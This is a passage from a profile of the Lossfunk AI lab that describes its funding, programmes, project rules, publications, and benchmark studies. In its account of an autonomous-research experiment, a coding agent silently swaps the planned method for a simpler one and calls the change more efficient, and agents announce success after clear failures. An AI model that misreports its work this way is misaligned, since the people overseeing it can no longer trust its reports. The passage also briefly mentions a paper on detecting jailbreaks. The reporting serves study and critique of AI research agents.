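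The second essay also makes the distinction between research and product work less clear, perhaps unintentionally. In it, Chopra measures the impact of a piece of work by how many future projects "will use or refer to" it. A popular software library would be very impactful by that measure, but by the manifesto's criteria it would be a good engineering outcome. Chopra could still argue that the library isn't research because it settles no open question.

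Lossfunk's own list of papers includes work of both kinds. METIS, a "mentoring engine", is a tool. Another title claims that "Inverse-Entropy Voting Beats Parallel Self-Consistency at Matched Compute". Inverse-entropy voting combines several answers from a language model and gives more weight to the confident ones, while self-consistency takes the most common of several independent answers. This paper also offers a method, but its title names the competing method and specifies that both get the same amount of computing, so other researchers can check the claim.

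## How Lossfunk is run and paid for, and what it has published

Chopra writes in Lossfunk's charter that he pays for the lab from "my personal funds", that he doesn't intend to raise venture capital, and that the lab therefore offers no employee stock options. Interns and fellows receive a stipend, which the lab reviews once a year and tries to raise in line with the cost of living, but residents don't. These rules date from 23 November 2025, and no newer charter seems to have replaced them. Chopra has apparently not published a budget, a headcount or the size of the stipends.

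The lab has outside contacts but no known outside funder. Lossfunk lists two partners on its residency page, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Jarvis Labs, but doesn't explain what they contribute. Computing credits seem likely. In 2026 the lab hosted an evening in Bangalore with ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. The invitation, *Funding the Frontier*, offered guests the chance to pitch ideas to five ARIA staff and practise designing a £50 million research programme. ARIA funds academics and startups, but there is no sign that it has given Lossfunk a grant.

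The charter also covers the rare case in which research turns into a business. Lossfunk would spin out a separate company, as universities do. The founding team would get most of the equity, research contributors might get some as advisors, and the lab would keep 5–10% as a licensing fee. An outside investor must first commit early-stage money as validation. This is a curious test for Chopra to set, since he counts taking venture capital too early among his mistakes at Nintee, but it saves him from having to judge his own lab's inventions. Because the lab's share is so small, a spinout would have to do very well before it covered much of the lab's costs.

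### The three programmes

People join Lossfunk through one of three programmes.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Intended entrant | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | 6 weeks | None | Coders and researchers who already know some AI | At least 15 hours a week, partly in the office |
| Internship | 3 to 6 months | Stipend | Undergraduate and graduate students | Full time |
| Fellowship | 1 year | Stipend | Researchers shortly before or after a PhD | Full time, in Bangalore |

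The residency has changed little since it was called Turing's Dream, apart from the attendance rule. Lossfunk says it has the rule because people from different fields rarely learn from each other by chance when they work remotely. Residents can keep a day job, and they still choose their own AI projects.

Residents' work may be shifting towards research, though two programmes of talks are too few to establish a trend. In the programme that included the dictation app, Lossfunk residents also presented a payment service for AI agents, an anime studio and a personalised tutor. The other programme, apparently from a later batch, has 13 talks by participants, and only one is obviously about a startup, a company that automates lasers for live events. Most of the other Lossfunk speakers had research questions. Kanak Raj, for example, found that when a variable changes several times in a text, language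 models tend to retrieve its first value instead of its latest. The bias appeared in 20 models and reached 53 percentage points. Raj restored accuracy to 93–100% by training an add-on equal to 0.24% of a model's weights. In his manifesto, Chopra asks for precise claims of this kind.

### From research plan to paper

Anyone who wants to do research at the lab starts with a plan. Chopra told NPCI that he has published almost 50 themes and that the lab takes on a project only if the plan fits one of them. The researcher then opens a channel on Slack, the messaging service where most of the lab's work takes place, and posts an update daily or nearly daily. Each update should take no more than ten minutes to write. If a channel goes quiet for more than two weeks, the lab assumes the project is inactive and may archive it.

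The more promising projects get a place in a weekly meeting with Chopra and other researchers, but they can lose it later. The lab also provides active projects with GPUs and with credits for OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account. It allocates these according to how active a project is and how well it fits the lab's focus. Researchers can book one-to-one discussions with Chopra. He told NPCI that he does his own research until about 3 pm, without meetings or messages, and then goes to the lab.

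According to the charter, a project typically takes six to nine months from conception to paper. Internships last three to six months, so most interns would have to stay longer or join a project already under way to see a paper through. Authorship follows academic custom. Everyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution becomes a co-author, and the primary author settles the order. If the co-authors can't agree, an internal committee mediates, with at least one senior researcher who had no part in the work.

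### The publication record

In March 2026 Lossfunk listed 13 papers on its home page. Nine were at workshops, smaller meetings attached to a conference that are usually less selective and often take early-stage work. Two were preprints, which authors post without peer review. One was in the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, in 2025. The last, on agents that learn to specialise, is listed only as "ICLR, 2026". The other ICLR entries all name a workshop, so this may be a main-conference paper.

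The ACL paper argues that a language model can itself judge which of two answers is better. Lossfunk had less to do with this paper than its place on the list suggests, because ACL's deadline that year was in February 2025, about three months before the lab seems to have begun its research in earnest. Chopra accurately told NPCI that undergraduates at the lab had published at "top conferences and workshops" within 12 months, though most of the papers were at workshops. Even so, 13 papers in about a year is a lot for a small lab of beginners.

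At least one residency project seems to have become a paper. Prathamesh Devadiga gave a talk on teaching a language model Tulu, a language of India's south-west coast that rarely appears in training data. The March list includes a workshop paper on the same problem.

ICML, one of the two conferences Chopra had named to NPCI as a measure of success, has since accepted his position paper *Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences* (2026). Position papers present an argument instead of new results. Chopra proposes a method called "productive confusion" for questions such as whether language models can be conscious. Researchers first separate the meanings a word has in ordinary language, then use them to invent questions that experiments can answer. For example, in the question of whether a language model has a "world model", "world" could mean the physical world or a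 board game, and each meaning suggests a different test.

The method gives a student with a question about consciousness and language somewhere to start. Academia seems more open to such questions than Chopra suggested when he complained that universities refuse them. ICML's reviewers, many of whom work at universities, accepted a paper about how to make progress on them.

### Four attempts at autonomous research

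*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) tested whether language models could take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with little human help. Trehan and Chopra used six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One produced ideas by combining two existing papers, and others proposed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the results, decided what to revise and outlined the paper. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. These were leading models in mid-2025.

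The team started from more than 135 papers and narrowed the ideas down to four, three of which failed. In one, the agents were meant to combine a complicated model of an environment with a tree-search planner. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, so the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described the change as more efficient. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift". In other cases, the agents kept testing a hypothesis when their baseline performed 95% below its published level, ignored instructions to use current software libraries, and announced success after obvious failures. One draft included the claim that it was "the first ever paper" in its field.

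The fourth idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The resulting paper showed that this can fail on models with stronger safety training. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. One human and two AI reviewers each scored it 4, a borderline accept, and a third AI reviewer gave it 6, a strong accept. The human reviewer called it "technically sound, with careful empirical evaluation" but found the scope limited and the comparisons too simple.

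These reviews are better evidence than the testimonials on Lossfunk's home page, which the lab chose itself. But the reviews assess a paper written mostly by software, and the AI reviewers may overlook some of the same errors as its authors.

The experiment was also less autonomous than the conference checklist suggests. Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI, with people doing only a final check and light copy-editing, but elsewhere they describe two rounds of joint editing with Claude Code, the second to tone down the paper's claims. People also chose the ideas, after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers whether they were feasible, and stopped most of the failed experiments.

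Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four attempts can show that these failures happen but not how often, though their paper's title makes a broader claim. They pointed out that research takes weeks or months, while the evaluator METR had estimated in November 2025 that a leading model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. That is still shorter than a research project, but it makes the "yet" in Trehan and Chopra's title much more important. Trehan has kept working on the subject and was due to present with Abhinav Kumar at the 2026 Lossfunk showcase on measuring "research taste" in language models.

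### Programming in obscure languages

Language models score 85–95% on standard programming tests, but they may have memorised much of what is on those tests. The second study, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), therefore set them easy problems in five languages that almost nobody uses and that AI companies have little reason to train on: Brainfuck, the joke language on the Turing's Dream page; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count; Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays; Befunge-98, whose programs run in four directions across a grid; and Unlambda, which has no variables.

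The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program must pass six tests to count as a solution. In the version of 10 March 2026, Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.2, o4-mini-high, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 Thinking using five prompting methods. GPT-5.2 had the best score in any language, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could see the errors from its program and try again up to five times. No model solved a problem above the easiest level. Showing the models three worked examples made no significant difference. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could run programs as it worked, reached 13.8% in Brainfuck, according to the *EsoLang-Bench* project page.

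Sharma and Chopra concluded that models had been relying on memory more than on "genuine reasoning". But the low scores could equally reflect how hard it is to write in an unfamiliar programming language without much practice. A person who had read the Brainfuck manual and had at most five attempts at each program would probably do badly too, and that wouldn't mean they couldn't reason.

The lab's next study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026), supports that second reading. The researchers gave six coding agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three answers to each problem. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude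 Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, Sonnet 4.6 66.3% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

The two best agents often avoided writing the obscure language directly. To add two numbers in Brainfuck, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, it could name things that Brainfuck leaves implicit, such as which memory cell holds which digit. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

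Explaining the trick to weaker agents helped them little. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. With a small library of helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64. The much weaker Haiku 4.5 improved only from four to seven with the library, so the code helped little unless the agent could already build on it.

In March, Sharma and Chopra wrote that success on their benchmark "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer". By that standard, GPT-5.4's results show that it reasons very well. OpenAI had released it on 5 March, five days before the first paper came out. The second study used newer models and a more generous set-up, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but its results contradicted the broad claim about reasoning within four months. The results still support a narrower claim, that models do badly in these languages when they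 have to write them directly with few attempts. Lossfunk deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own earlier claim so quickly. The June paper is also better by the manifesto's standards, since it removes one component at a time and limits its conclusion about the trick to the two languages where the effect was large.

The first paper gives the best model's average score as 3.8% in one place and 6.2% in another, while the scores in its table average about 4.2%. A later revision replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and updates two of the other models, yet it reports the same best results, nine of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and five in Brainfuck, and the same p-value for the worked examples, 0.505. Such a match would be very unlikely if the team had rerun everything with the new models, so it is unclear which models these figures describe.

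### Where the rules pull against the ideals

Chopra wants every project to start from somebody's deep curiosity, but he also wrote the lab's list of research themes. He told NPCI that the list ensures "alignment between my interest, lab interest and that person's interest". It has almost 50 themes, so it probably excludes few good questions about AI. The weekly meetings and computing credits may influence people more, because they continue throughout a project and favour work close to the lab's focus.

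The papers are also much less adventurous than the themes. None of the 13 on the March list was about the multiverse, consciousness or the brain, and most measured or tried to improve language models. Two of the five papers the lab announced as coming soon were more unusual, one on AI consciousness and the other Chopra's position paper. Chopra put the strange questions among the themes himself, so his control of the themes can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a student can test a language model, but not a theory of consciousness, in a few months for very little money.

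Chopra warns researchers in his manifesto against aiming for papers, but the lab's travel policy gives them another reason to choose safe questions. Lossfunk pays for a paper's primary author to attend if one of 15 listed conferences accepts the paper for its main track. It will also pay for a relevant meeting after a paper in a journal such as *Nature* or *Science*. Workshop papers don't qualify, though the lab may make exceptions. Lossfunk would not normally have paid the fare from Bangalore for an intern with a workshop paper at ICLR 2026 in Rio de Janeiro.

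Chopra could reasonably answer that main conferences demand stronger evidence, so the policy rewards rigour. The policy also applies only after a paper is finished, and few people would choose nine months of work for a trip. So far it has had little visible effect either way. It was in the charter by November 2025, and given how long projects take, researchers had probably started most of the papers on the March list before then.

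Depending on one person's money is a more serious risk. It lets Chopra pay for a strange project without persuading anyone else, but the charter mentions no endowment or other source of money that would keep the lab going without him. He says he loses interest once a project's early stage is over. He handed over Wingify after about eight years and closed Nintee after about two.

Research may hold Chopra's attention for longer, because each new question is another early stage. The lab is also small, and most people stay for two years at most, so closing it would disrupt fewer careers than closing a university department. The charter describes Lossfunk as "currently" funded by Chopra, which allows for grants later. Sushrut Thorat could perhaps lead the research without Chopra, though somebody would still have to pay for it. Thorat and Chopra shared the supervision of the June study equally,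 and Thorat was due to open the 2026 showcase by describing the lab's direction.
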